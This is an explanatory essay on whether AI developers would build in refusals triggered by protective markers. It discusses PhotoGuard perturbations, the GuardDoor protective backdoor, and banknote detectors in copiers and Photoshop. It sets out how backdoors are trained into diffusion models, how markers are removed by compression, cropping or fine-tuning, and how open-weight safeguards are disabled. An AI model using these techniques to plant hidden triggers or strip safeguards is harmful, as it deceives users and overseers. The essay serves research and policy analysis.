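# Would AI developers build in refusals triggered by protective markers?

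## Protective markers and what they would ask of AI developers

A protective marker is a signal that someone places in or on content to ask machines not to process it. It can be a printed pattern, a hidden watermark, an entry in a file's metadata, a line of text or a notice. Most markers work only if the maker of a scanner, chatbot or image editor has built the product to look for them and stop when it finds one. Some colour photocopiers, for example, detect a marker on banknotes and refuse to copy them. Some researchers want AI developers to protect photographs in a similar way.

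Suppose a woman wants to post a photograph of herself at a friend's wedding. She first sends it to a service that adds a faint pattern to the pixels, then posts the returned copy, which looks the same to her. A stranger saves the copy, uploads it to an AI image editor and types a request for a version in which police are leading her away in handcuffs. The editor detects the pattern and shows a message saying it cannot edit this picture.

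The scene is invented, but *GuardDoor* (Zeng, Cao and Lin, 2025) proposes something close to it. The pattern in the pixels is the marker, and the service that added it is the issuer. In *GuardDoor* the issuer is the company that runs the editor, but it could also be a public registry or a trade body. The detector is the part of the product that looks for the marker, either a separate program or something the model has learned. A built-in refusal is one that the maker puts into the product so that it declines whenever it detects the marker. The stranger now has a reason to remove the pattern, fool the detector or find another editor.

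The handcuffs played no part in the refusal. The editor would also have declined if the stranger had asked for a bluer sky. Ordinary content moderation depends on what a request or a picture contains, whereas a refusal triggered by a marker depends on which picture it is. In *VETO*, Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) justify this approach on the grounds that consent to editing concerns individual images, and that an instruction that is harmless in general can do harm when applied to a particular person.

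Such a blunt rule also blocks legitimate edits. If the woman later wants to crop a stray elbow out of her own photograph, the editor will refuse her too, unless it has some way to identify her. A false refusal like this one blocks a use that the marker was not meant to stop; other false refusals block content that carries no marker. Markers can also be forged, meaning placed by someone with no right to them. A company could mark a press photograph of its own oil spill to keep other people from working with it. An issuer who wants to prevent that has to check who is requesting the marker, which is much more work than adding a pattern to some pixels.

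### Four kinds of marker

The wedding photograph carried a registered mark, one that the issuer and the makers of detectors have agreed on beforehand. On paper this can be a printed pattern, such as the small circles on many banknotes. In a digital file it is usually a watermark, a signal hidden in an image, sound or text that software can read and people normally do not notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual forms as subtle patterns in the pixels of a picture or in an audio wave, and slight biases in the choice of words in a text. A product cannot recognize a watermark that its maker does not know about.

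A flag in the data is simpler. Image files can hold metadata, which is information about the picture, and a flag is a metadata entry with a fixed meaning. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, defines a "Data Mining" property whose possible values include a general prohibition, a prohibition on training generative AI, and a prohibition on everything except search engine indexing. IPTC tells publishers that one advantage is that the preference travels with the picture, for example from a photo agency to the website of a newspaper that buys it.

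A flag against training does not cover the stranger in the example, because he is running a finished model on one new input, which engineers call inference. The *Training and Data Mining Assertion*, a draft specification from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), has separate entries for training and for inference, each of which the owner can set to "allowed", "notAllowed" or "constrained". So at least one format would let the woman object to inference specifically.

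Plain text is the most open kind of marker, since anyone can write and read it. Some text markers follow a fixed format, such as a website's robots.txt file, which names automated visitors and lists the pages they should leave alone. Others are fixed strings of characters, or ordinary sentences addressed to any AI system that may be reading the page. IPTC (2025) lists several of these text files for publishers who want to keep their work out of AI training. It also recommends firewalls, which let the publisher's own machine turn visitors away. A marker is only a request, so somebody else's product has to carry out the refusal.

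The last kind is a perturbation, a set of small changes to an image's pixels, computed to make an AI system misread it. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, call the process of adding one "immunizing" a photograph. Many AI editors first pass a picture through an encoder, a network that turns it into a compact list of numbers, and then work from those numbers. The simpler of their two methods searches for the change $\delta$ to a photograph $x$ that solves

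$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z\|_2^2$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder and $z$ is the list of numbers that the encoder produces for some useless target, such as a plain grey image. The condition under the "min" caps how far any single pixel value may move; they set the cap $\epsilon$ at 16/255, chosen to be large enough to disturb the editor and too small for people to notice. To a person the result still looks like the photograph. To the editor it looks roughly like a grey rectangle, and the edit comes out wrong.

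A perturbation of this sort is unusual among protective markers because it needs nobody's agreement. The photograph's owner uses it to make the model fail, even though the developer has not built in a refusal. But perturbations can also lead to refusals. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) targets the moderation software that commercial editors run on every uploaded picture. It slightly alters a harmless photograph until the software misclassifies it as gore or pornography and the editor refuses to process it. The owner is then using a refusal that the developer built for a different purpose. Salman and colleagues suggest that developers could go further and deliberately train future models to fail on photographs that carry today's perturbations, which would make the perturbation a registered mark like any other.

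### Where the refusal can sit

A developer who agrees to honour a marker has to decide where in the product to put the refusal. The least disruptive place is probably a safety filter in front of the model. A safety filter is a classifier that checks an input or an output for forbidden content and blocks the request if it finds any. Large commercial editors already run several. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the sequence for one current editor. A language model checks the request against company policy before it goes to the image system. A second model then inspects all the text and images going in, and later the finished picture, before the user sees it. If the second model finds a violation at either point, the user gets no image. Developers could add a marker detector to the checks on incoming images without changing the image model.

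The developer can also train the refusal into the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to an input. Zeng and colleagues do this with what they call a protective backdoor, a response trained in on purpose so that a marked photograph yields, for example, a black image. There is no separate detector to find or switch off, because the same network both recognizes the mark and produces the failed output. The user may not get a polite refusal message either. The developer has to do extra training and take some care that the editor still works on unmarked pictures.

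The refusal can also be built into the product or service around the model. In 2026 the social network X added a switch to its upload menu meant to stop Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI, from altering a picture the user posts. According to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*, the switch only stops other users from tagging Grok in a reply to ask for an edit. It controls which requests X passes to Grok. Web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies, work similarly, because a crawler that obeys robots.txt leaves the page alone before any model can read it.

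The three places differ in what a developer must do to add a refusal, and even more in what a user must do to remove it.

### Marks that block and marks that only trace

AI companies already mark many pictures, but mostly to show where they came from rather than to protect them. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes two marks that the company puts on images its tools produce. One is signed metadata in the format of C2PA, an industry coalition for recording where media come from. The metadata can include details such as who made a picture and how, with a cryptographic signature that lets others check the source. The other is SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, which holds less information but can better survive screenshots and other changes that destroy metadata. Anyone can upload a picture to a public tool that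 looks for both marks. If the tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because someone may have removed them.

These marks help people find out afterwards where a picture came from, but they don't stop anyone from making it. Suppose the editor in the example had no detector and did as the stranger asked. The handcuffs picture might have left the system with both marks intact, and a careful journalist could then have established that it came from an AI tool, but the woman's colleagues might already have seen it. Salman and colleagues criticize watermarking and fake-image detection in general for the same reason, that a manipulated picture can do its harm before anyone flags it.

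The same watermarking method could be used for tracing or protection, depending on who applies the mark and what a product does on finding it. The company that made the tool usually adds a tracing mark to the output, and the customer still gets the picture. With a protective marker, somebody outside the company marks the input, and the product refuses the customer's request. A company's willingness to add tracing marks is therefore weak evidence about whether it would refuse requests because of protective markers. If someone strips out a protective marker, the editor will process the photograph like any other, whereas stripping out a tracing mark leaves an unlabelled picture.

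### Closed and open-weight models

Whether a refusal lasts depends heavily on who holds the model. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer keeps control of the refusals. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, the first four of which are commonly called closed. The levels range from models that no outsider can use to models published with their weights, code and training data and no restrictions on use.

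The developer of a closed editor can put a marker detector in front of the model and quickly apply it to every user. If someone finds a way round it, the developer can fix it for everybody at once. The developer of an open-weight editor can do neither. A person who downloads the weights gets the model without the company's website or filters, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls such external safeguards trivial to disable on models of this kind. A refusal trained into the weights does come with the download, but the new owner can try to remove it by fine-tuning the model, that is, training it a little further on examples of their own choosing. When OpenAI released two open-weight language models in August 2025, it warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past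 their refusals, and that the company would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so if developers agree on a marker next year, the copies people downloaded this year will not include refusals triggered by it.

Built-in refusals can still be useful where open-weight models exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also observes that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. A stranger who makes cruel pictures on a whim may well give up at the first refusal. Researchers disagree about which kind of person to plan for. Grebe and colleagues assume an attacker who runs an open-weight editor at home, where no company can moderate its use. Nasery and colleagues concentrate on commercial editors, partly because those produce much better pictures and so are more useful to someone with bad intentions.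 It is uncertain how long that advantage will last. The *Singapore Consensus* puts the most advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, though it refers to AI models in general, not image editors.

### Three questions for every case

Machines that refuse to process marked content predate modern AI. Those earlier examples, and what AI systems did with markers in 2025 and 2026, are the best available evidence on whether developers would build in such refusals and what the effects would be. Three questions apply to each case.

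A manufacturer might adopt a protective marker because a law requires it, because an important institution asks, or because the refusal protects the manufacturer from trouble. That motive may not carry over to other markers. A company that would gladly refuse to copy money may feel differently about refusing to edit holiday photographs, because the false refusals would affect paying customers and the benefit would go to people who may never have used the product.

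Protective markers should be judged by how hard they are to evade, even if none is perfect. Salman and colleagues point out that people could fake photographs with Photoshop long before AI editors arrived, and they aim only to make AI-powered manipulation harder. Nasery and colleagues distinguish a weak adversary, who has only classical image processing, from a strong one, who can run other AI models on the picture to clean it first. It also matters whether an evasion requires expertise. If only an expert can perform it, most of the protection remains until the expert publishes the method as a free program.

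A user who dislikes the detector in an open-source image editor can delete it and rebuild the program. Open-weight models raise the same problem for AI, though it predates them. For products that anyone can modify, it matters whether the makers included a detector in the first place, whether users removed it, and whether any law or contract could be enforced against those who did.

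## The proposal to train image editors to fail on marked photographs

PhotoGuard, which Salman and colleagues built at MIT in 2023, adds perturbations to a photograph that make an AI editor treat it roughly as a grey rectangle. Most of their paper is about breaking editors without the developers' help. Near the end they admit that this may not work for long and suggest that developers train future editors to fail on photographs with these perturbations. Two years later Zeng and colleagues built and tested a version of that idea in *GuardDoor*.

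### How PhotoGuard breaks an edit

PhotoGuard targets diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. During training, the developer adds random noise to real images and trains a network to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, removing a little noise at each step. The popular open models of 2023 did this on compressed lists of numbers instead of pixels. An encoder turned images into these lists, and a decoder turned the result back into a picture. To edit an existing photograph, the program starts from the encoder's version of it and uses the typed request to guide the denoising.

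PhotoGuard's simpler method corrupts the encoder's version, but the typed request still gets through. Salman and colleagues give the example of a photograph of two men and the request "Two men in a wedding". With the immunized copy, the editor still produced two men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws. Their second method therefore goes after the whole editing process. It searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

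$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{targ}}\|_2^2$$

where $f$ is the entire editor, from uploaded photograph to finished picture, and $x_{\text{targ}}$ is the useless picture that it should produce, for instance a plain grey one. As before, $x$ is the photograph and $\epsilon$ caps how far any pixel value may move. With this method the wedding suits disappear too. It is also much more expensive, because the search has to trace the effect of each pixel change through every denoising step. That was too much for the memory of their largest graphics card, so they traced only a few steps.

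They tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model, by making 60 edits of immunized photographs and comparing them with the same edits of untouched ones. One measure was SSIM, which scores structural similarity. Identical images score 1, and a lower score means the edit was spoiled more. Random noise of the same strength gave a score of 0.75, the simpler method 0.58 and the second method 0.50.

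Salman and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. Cropping, rotating or filtering the picture may disable the perturbation, which they hope to fix with sturdier perturbations. A perturbation computed against a current model may also have no effect on a later one, and they don't think better perturbations alone can fix this.

Later tests support the second worry. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, computed perturbations against Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tried them on other versions. With PhotoGuard's simpler method, SSIM was 0.42 on version 1.5 and 0.32 on version 2.0. The perturbation therefore carried over very well, but version 2 kept the encoder of the 1.x models, as Pandey (2026) notes in *Déjà VAE*. On Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, SSIM was 0.65. That figure comes from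 a separate test, so the comparison is rough, but Lee and colleagues also report that all the methods they tried tended to do worse on version 3. Nasery and colleagues found that earlier perturbations which ruined edits on a local copy of FLUX did not protect photographs from commercial editors.

A researcher interviewed by the University of Texas at San Antonio pointed out that an artist can't strengthen the protection on a picture that is already online, while an attacker can try again as often as they like.

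### Planting old perturbations in new models

Salman and colleagues propose that a company developing a diffusion model run a service that immunizes photographs against it by adding perturbations. People could use the service, as could the platforms that host their pictures. When the company trained its next model, it would plant a protective backdoor triggered by the existing perturbations, so a model trained in 2026 would still fail to edit a photograph immunized in 2023. The proposal depends on developers taking part, and Salman and colleagues write of policy that would "encourage—or compel" them to do so.

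A perturbation that also serves as a trigger can work against models released before and after the scheme starts. It disrupts the models it was computed against, including copies people have already downloaded, by the ordinary PhotoGuard method. Later models fail because their developers have trained them to fail on photographs that contain it.

Salman and colleagues also argue that their scheme has unusually favourable incentives, because the company that trains the model also makes the perturbations and so has no reason to train a model that resists them. They contrast this with earlier attempts to alter photographs so that facial recognition companies could not learn from them. Those companies were working against the photographers, and could win by waiting for a newer model that the alteration no longer fooled.

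This argument is good, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the word "incentive" suggests. It shows that a developer who has agreed to honour the marks can keep doing so, and that the contest between photograph owners and that developer would stop. It doesn't show why a developer would agree in the first place. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, was more generous in MIT EECS's *Using AI to protect against AI image manipulation*. He credited the paper with the insight that developers have strong incentives to offer such protection to their users, and added that the law might one day require it. But the woman in the wedding photograph may not use the editor at all. The user is the stranger who uploaded her picture, and the protection makes the product worse for him.

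Salman seems not to have relied on the incentive. In the MIT article, he asked policymakers to consider making protection mandatory. According to VentureBeat's *MIT CSAIL unveils PhotoGuard, an AI defense against unauthorized image manipulation*, he also said that broad cooperation from developers "might require some policy action". Compulsion would seem unnecessary if companies already stood to gain.

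The scheme also wouldn't stop people who use image editors without this training. Tramèr warned that once a company commits to a mark and people start using it, the mark has to hold up against motivated adversaries, who might have better models from elsewhere. He called this "a hard open problem".

### GuardDoor step by step

Zeng and colleagues, at Pennsylvania State University, published *GuardDoor* in March 2025. *Attack as Defense* (2024) had already described a protective backdoor for image editing, planted mainly in LaMa, a program that fills in missing parts of a picture. Noise added to the area to be protected triggers the backdoor. *GuardDoor* is closer to what Salman and colleagues had in mind, because it describes the whole arrangement between a model's developer and the owners of photographs.

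The proposal addresses a problem with PhotoGuard. A perturbation that has to disrupt an editor without the developer's help must be strong enough to survive compression but too faint for people to notice, and these requirements conflict. If the developer cooperates by training the editor to fail on marked photographs, the editor only has to recognize the mark.

Zeng and colleagues use the noise pattern left by an autoencoder, which the developer already has, as the trigger. An autoencoder consists of an encoder that compresses a picture into a list of numbers and a decoder trained with it to rebuild the picture from those numbers. The rebuilt picture looks the same to a person, but the decoder leaves faint, fine-grained noise all over it. To mark a photograph, the developer passes it through the autoencoder once and returns the result.

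The pattern depends on the content of each picture. If the developer instead stamped the same pattern on every photograph, a stranger could submit their own pictures, compare them with the marked versions to work out the pattern, and subtract it from other people's photographs. Marking takes 0.031 seconds per picture, compared with 11.8 seconds for PhotoGuard, which has to run a new search for every photograph.

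The developer then fine-tunes the editor's encoder so that marked photographs come out as if they were black. The training looks for encoder weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\psi(f_\theta(x)),\, x\big) \;+\; \alpha\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(h_\phi(x)),\, f_\theta(x_{\text{tar}})\big)$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary training picture, $f_\theta$ is the encoder that the developer is retraining, and $g_\psi$ is the editor's decoder, which the developer leaves unchanged. $h_\phi$ is the autoencoder that adds the mark, so $h_\phi(x)$ is the marked version of $x$. The target, $x_{\text{tar}}$, is a black image. $\mathcal{L}$ measures the squared-difference ($L_2$) distance between its two inputs.

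The first term preserves the editor's usefulness by penalizing any difference between an unmarked picture and the same picture after it has been encoded and decoded. The second term provides the protection by penalizing the encoder when its list of numbers for a marked picture differs from its list for the black image. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts, and Zeng and colleagues chose 0.5. They needed this weight because the encoder learned the protective response quickly and became slightly worse at handling unmarked pictures. Together, the two terms train the encoder to treat marked and unmarked pictures completely differently, even when they look alike to a person.

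Retraining only the encoder takes less compute than retraining the whole model. The retrained encoder also discards the content of a marked photograph before denoising starts, so the randomness in denoising is unlikely to recover it.

### What the test measured

Zeng and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the model's own autoencoder to add the marks. They trained on 3,600 pictures, half celebrity faces and half paintings, and tested on 400 others. The comparison included PhotoGuard's simpler method and EditShield, another perturbation method, designed to withstand some image processing. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 10, with higher scores for stronger protection. The team then ran the marked pictures through several processes that might remove the marks and repeated the test.

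| What happened to the marked picture first | PhotoGuard | EditShield | GuardDoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.58 | 6.14 | 9.98 |
| Added noise | 5.43 | 5.88 | 9.60 |
| AI upscaling, then shrinking | 4.86 | 5.47 | 9.19 |
| DiffPure (another diffusion model redraws it lightly) | 4.55 | 4.79 | 9.05 |
| JPEG compression | 4.47 | 4.59 | 8.21 |
| IMPRESS (a program made to undo perturbations) | 4.13 | 5.53 | 7.18 |

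GuardDoor's worst score is better than any other method's best, which is a strong result, but the scale somewhat favors it. The instructions to GPT-4o define a 10 as a completely obscured picture, "e.g., black or grey", and GuardDoor trains the encoder to aim for a black picture. PhotoGuard tends to produce garbled scenes instead. A garbled scene might get a 5 and still have protected the person in it, because nobody would believe it. Zeng and colleagues also left out PhotoGuard's stronger method.

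The scores are also averages, so 7.18 might mean that every picture came out badly damaged, or that most came out black and a fair number came out almost clean. The difference matters to a woman with one photograph to protect. On a separate collection of faces not used in training, the score after IMPRESS fell to 6.29, while paintings by artists new to the model did better, at 8.86.

Plain JPEG compression matters more than its place in the table suggests, because ordinary websites and messaging apps routinely compress pictures even when nobody is trying to remove a mark. GuardDoor holds up fairly well against it, with a score of 8.21. But the test used only removal methods from earlier research on perturbations, none of them designed specifically to attack GuardDoor.

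The fine-tuning appears to do little harm to unmarked pictures. Zeng and colleagues encoded and decoded pictures before and after it, and the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and rebuilt pictures fell from 0.548 to 0.532. They infer from this that editing still works, though the test measured how well the model reproduces pictures, not how well it edits them.

### Innocent pictures with the same trace

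The trigger is convenient because the autoencoder produces it automatically. But the autoencoder also leaves the same kind of trace on pictures that nobody asked to protect, which may be the trigger's worst flaw.

Stable Diffusion's decoder produces every picture the model generates, and Pandey studied how recognizable this makes the pictures. His method passes a picture through an autoencoder and measures how much it changes. A camera photograph changes noticeably, but a picture that came from that autoencoder's decoder hardly changes. He tested the method on pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion, including version 2, using each version's exact decoder. With the threshold set to wrongly flag about 5% of real photographs, it caught 94–100% of the generated pictures.

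Suppose a user asks a GuardDoor editor for a picture of a lighthouse, then uploads the result and asks for a stormier sky. The picture came from the decoder, which GuardDoor leaves unchanged, so it probably carries something very close to the protective mark. The encoder's training included no generated pictures that it should treat as unmarked, so there is a real chance that the user gets a black rectangle. Zeng and colleagues report no test of this, and Pandey's detector is not their encoder, so it remains a prediction. A developer would want to check it first, because customers often edit a picture several times in a row.

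Real photographs can pick up the trace as well. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) studied inpainting, in which a user selects part of a picture and the model redraws it. They found that inpainting editors commonly pass the entire photograph through the autoencoder, which slightly changes even the parts the user left alone. In one test, a detector flagged 91% of real photographs as AI-made when they had only been through an autoencoder. So an editor trained to fail on the trace could reject a user's own holiday picture after a single edit, such as removing a lamp post.

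A developer might avoid these false refusals by keeping a separate autoencoder just for marking. Pandey's results give some reason to think this would work, because the trace seems to be quite specific to one decoder. When he replaced the exact decoder with a near-identical version, the replacement caught only 7–42% of the same pictures. But the trace is also fragile. A single resize followed by a JPEG re-save, or a mild blur, lowered the performance of his trained detectors by 19 to 27 percentage points. A developer who made the mark more specific would have to make sure it still survived being posted online.

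### Who may ask for the mark

Zeng and colleagues suggest that owners might pay the developer, or offer some other incentive, to mark their photographs, but they describe no step for checking that the person who sends an image owns it. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, a forger wouldn't need to ask the developer for a mark, because anyone can download the model, including its autoencoder.

Forgery would do less damage here than it might in a scheme with a central register of protected works, because the mark is only in one particular copy. If an oil company marks a press photograph of its spill, the newspaper's original remains as editable as before, and the mark has no effect unless the company gets its own copy into circulation. The wedding guest can also still crop the elbow out of her photograph if she kept the unmarked file.

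The owner's protection is just as narrow. It doesn't cover copies she posted last year, or the nearly identical picture a cousin took from the next table. *PersGuard* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tries to deal with this by protecting a person or object instead of a file. It addresses personalization, in which someone fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of a person so that it can produce new ones. It proposes that large AI companies take requests from individuals or government agencies and plant backdoors for the relevant faces or designs before releasing a model. Anyone who then fine-tunes the model on a protected face is supposed to get, say, a different person in every picture.

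That covers the cousin's photograph in principle, but who may ask for a backdoor then matters much more. A backdoor for a face restricts what people can do with any picture of that person, not just with one marked file. A government agency could ask for one on behalf of a minister who dislikes satire. Liu and colleagues leave the decision to the company.

### Copies released before the backdoor

Liu and colleagues also concede that their protection doesn't apply if someone uses a clean model. They expect this to be uncommon, because most people lack the computing power to train their own model and use whatever is publicly available. But older models are publicly available too. Someone who already has a copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 doesn't need to train a model, and a GuardDoor mark will have no effect on that copy.

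PhotoGuard's one advantage is that its perturbations are meant to disrupt old models directly, and training new models to fail on them would extend the effect. GuardDoor's fainter mark doesn't disrupt old models, but it works more reliably on models whose developers cooperate. A photograph's owner could in theory apply both, but the perturbation would bring back the visible noise that GuardDoor was supposed to avoid, and the two changes might interfere with each other.

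Each new editor would also have to recognize every mark the developer had ever issued, including marks made with an autoencoder the developer stopped using years ago. The developer would need to keep the old autoencoder, use it to produce marked training pictures, and check the result again for every release. If several developers ran their own schemes, a photograph's owner would need a separate mark for each. Zeng and colleagues tested one mark on one model, so their work doesn't show whether a photograph could carry several marks at once.

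### The same mechanism as an attack

Most research on backdoors in image models treats them as a danger. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues) calls them a significant threat to people who download diffusion models or use them through a company's service, and offers a way to detect inputs that carry a trigger. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (Zhai, 2025) looks for prompts that cause unusual activity inside the model early in image generation.

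The protective and hostile versions can use almost the same engineering. In *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (June 2025), Chen, Huang and colleagues trained the image editor InstructPix2Pix to produce one fixed picture whenever the input carried a hidden watermark. As in *GuardDoor*, one part of the training taught the model to fail on marked pictures and another kept it working on the rest. Chen and colleagues mention owners who want to prevent unauthorized edits, but they present the method as an attack and report an "attack success rate".

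Their experiment is rather encouraging about false refusals if the method is used for protection. They tried three existing watermarking methods. The best, StegaStamp, triggered the backdoor in 95.6% of marked pictures and no unmarked ones. The worst triggered it in 55.2% of marked pictures and 11.4% of unmarked ones. A deliberate watermark seems a safer trigger than the trace left by an autoencoder, because ordinary editing would not add a watermark by accident.

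The protection often fails after ordinary changes to the picture. StegaStamp still worked on 85.1% of marked pictures after JPEG compression, but on only 19.7% after cropping and resizing, 20.1% after blurring and 1.9% after rotation. Compression also caused false triggers in 8.3% of unmarked pictures. Someone who rotates a photograph slightly before uploading it may defeat the protection without knowing it was there.

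A developer that adopted the proposal may have one team planting a backdoor while its security staff screen training data and test models for hidden triggers. Any tool that catches hostile triggers could also catch the company's own, so the company would need a list of exceptions, and an attacker would want to get onto that list. Outsiders who examine the model would find behaviour that looks like sabotage. The company could explain it publicly, but customers would then have to trust that the announced backdoor is the only one.

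Developers could still build a protective backdoor, but on a closed service a separate detector that checks each upload is better in nearly every way. This is partly because the company can let verified owners edit their own marked photographs and can switch the detector off if it starts refusing unmarked ones. A backdoor has the advantage only in models that people download, and even there users can try to train it out.

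### Whether any developer has adopted it

No AI developer is publicly known to have adopted PhotoGuard's marking service, GuardDoor or another scheme that trains an editor to fail on marked photographs. The early stage of the work may be a reason, as well as lack of interest. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that PhotoGuard was a proof of concept and that its team advised people not to use it on their photographs yet. *GuardDoor* is an experiment on a single model.

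The social network X is a better test of the incentive argument, because X and xAI together control a platform full of people's photographs and an AI editor, so they could have offered protection without negotiating with anyone. Instead, in December 2025, X gave its users a button for editing any picture on the site with Grok. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) quoted users who complained that they couldn't opt out, and reported that photographers and artists were discussing deleting their work.

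The switch that lets people block some Grok edits of their uploads came later, and Engadget judged that it was probably a response to a scandal. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days at the start of 2026, including about 23,000 depicting children. The switch doesn't mark the picture itself, so it doesn't protect a copy that someone saves and uploads to another editor. One company's conduct is weak evidence about the rest of the industry, but X and xAI acted only after a public outcry, even though they had about as easy a chance to protect photographs as any developer will get.

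## Banknote detection in photocopiers and image software

Companies have already built refusals into ordinary products on a very large scale. Many colour photocopiers, printers, scanners and image editors check for markers on banknotes and stop when they find one. These checks have existed in some form for about thirty years, so they offer much better evidence on adoption and evasion than GuardDoor's single experiment.

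Central banks' first defence needed no help from manufacturers. Murdoch (2006), in *Software detection of banknote images*, explains that designers gave banknotes patterns that come out wrong in a low-resolution copy. A scanner that takes $f_s$ samples per millimetre can record at most $f_s/2$ lines per millimetre, and finer lines appear in the copy as false, coarser stripes. For example, a scanner taking 10 samples per millimetre records 9 lines per millimetre as $|9-10| = 1$ line per millimetre, which is coarse enough for anyone to see. A scanner that takes 20 samples per millimetre records the same lines correctly.

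PhotoGuard has much the same weakness. The central banks asked the makers of the machines to cooperate, the same remedy that Salman and colleagues would later propose. Mitchell, in *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*, traces this to a study group on colour copiers and scanners that the central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, set up in the early 1990s.

### Five small rings

Since about 1996, many banknotes have carried a pattern of five small circles, which the central banks did not explain to the public. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, discovered it in early 2002 while experimenting with a Xerox colour copier that would not copy banknotes. He called it the EURion constellation, after Orion and EUR, the currency code for the euro. A 1994 patent application suggests that Omron, a Japanese electronics company, designed both the pattern and the method of detecting it.

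Designers usually disguise the circles. They appear among the stars on euro notes, as the heads of musical notes on an old £20 note, and as the zeros in the small yellow "20"s scattered over a $20 bill.

Kuhn (2002), in *The EURion Constellation*, needed only one page to describe the pattern. The circles are a millimetre across, usually yellow but often green or orange, and they show up best in the blue part of a colour scan, because yellow ink absorbs blue light. He noted that a copier could easily find them with a matched filter, which slides a small template over the scan and scores the match at every position $u$:

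$$R(u) = \sum_{v} T(v)\, I(u+v)$$

Here $I$ is the brightness of the scan in blue light, $T$ is the template, a small picture of one circle, and $v$ runs over the template's pixels. $R(u)$ is large where the scan looks like the template. The copier then checks whether five of the circles are in the right arrangement, and refuses the job if they are.

Such a simple marker is easy to forge. In 2004 a member of a cryptography mailing list, signing as richard, reported that five circles on an otherwise blank sheet triggered a currency-detection message on one copier. Some cheques and property title certificates now carry the pattern too. In December 2025, victims of a data breach at an American health insurer received settlement cheques printed with it, which may have prevented recipients from making colour copies for their records. These uses do little harm, but they show that a marker central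 banks adopted for money can spread to documents those banks have nothing to do with.

### A sealed detector for personal computers

By 2000 the central banks were more worried about home computers than office copiers. The governors of the G10 central banks met in Basel on 8 May that year and authorised a system to deter counterfeiting on PCs. *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts such meetings, adds that the group working on the system had already begun asking manufacturers and software developers to support it.

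That group is now called the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), and its product is the Counterfeit Deterrence System. Digimarc, an American watermarking company, developed the detection code. According to Mitchell, the system embeds Digimarc's watermark in the banknote's artwork, and a detector in the image editor, printer or scanner looks for it.

Adobe put the detector into Photoshop CS, which came out in October 2003, without telling its customers. CBS News reported that it came to light about three months later, after a customer complained on a support forum about the program's strange behaviour with a picture of a $20 bill. Kevin Connor, Adobe's director of product management, wrote in an email of 7 January 2004 that the outcry had taken "a little longer than I expected". The email is on the website of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.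 His correspondent had supplied Adobe with a communications kit, but it was designed for journalists and telephone calls, so Connor had to draft a response for the forum himself.

The central banks announced the system in March 2004. BIS's *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* says "several leading" hardware and software manufacturers adopted it voluntarily, but names none. In a conference talk that December, *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security*, Murdoch and Laurie (2004) listed Photoshop, Jasc's Paint Shop Pro, printer drivers from HP and scanner software from Canon. CBS News also found that a graphics program from Ulead blocked images of currency, while Microsoft said Windows itself did not contain the technology.

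When an application detects a banknote, it shows a message that it does not support the unauthorised processing of banknote images, with a link to the central banks' website on reproduction rules. Photoshop doesn't open the picture. Some printers printed about an inch of the note and then the website's address.

### What the detector looks for

*Software Detection of Currency* (Murdoch, 2004) showed that the new software did not look for the same rings as the photocopiers, contrary to what many people had assumed. Murdoch used a program to generate altered pictures of banknotes and recorded which of them the software rejected.

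Murdoch tested a picture of a piece of a £10 note with every known ring on it, and the software opened it normally. When he made the piece one column of pixels wider, the software refused to open it, even after he blanked out the rings. Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro also rejected a piece of a $20 bill with no complete set of rings. A complete set of rings was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to trigger a refusal. The two programs gave the same results even on borderline pictures, which suggested that they contained the same code. Inside that code, Murdoch found the letters "DMRC", Digimarc's stock symbol.

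He also mapped which parts of a £20 note set off the detector. On a scan more than 3,500 pixels wide, some squares of about 320 pixels a side were enough. Murdoch and Laurie later reported that the overall mix of colours did not trigger the detector, and that detection was strongest in areas resembling the output of a security printing technique that varies the angle of very fine lines. These findings are consistent with a watermark spread through the artwork, though the central banks have never published the method.

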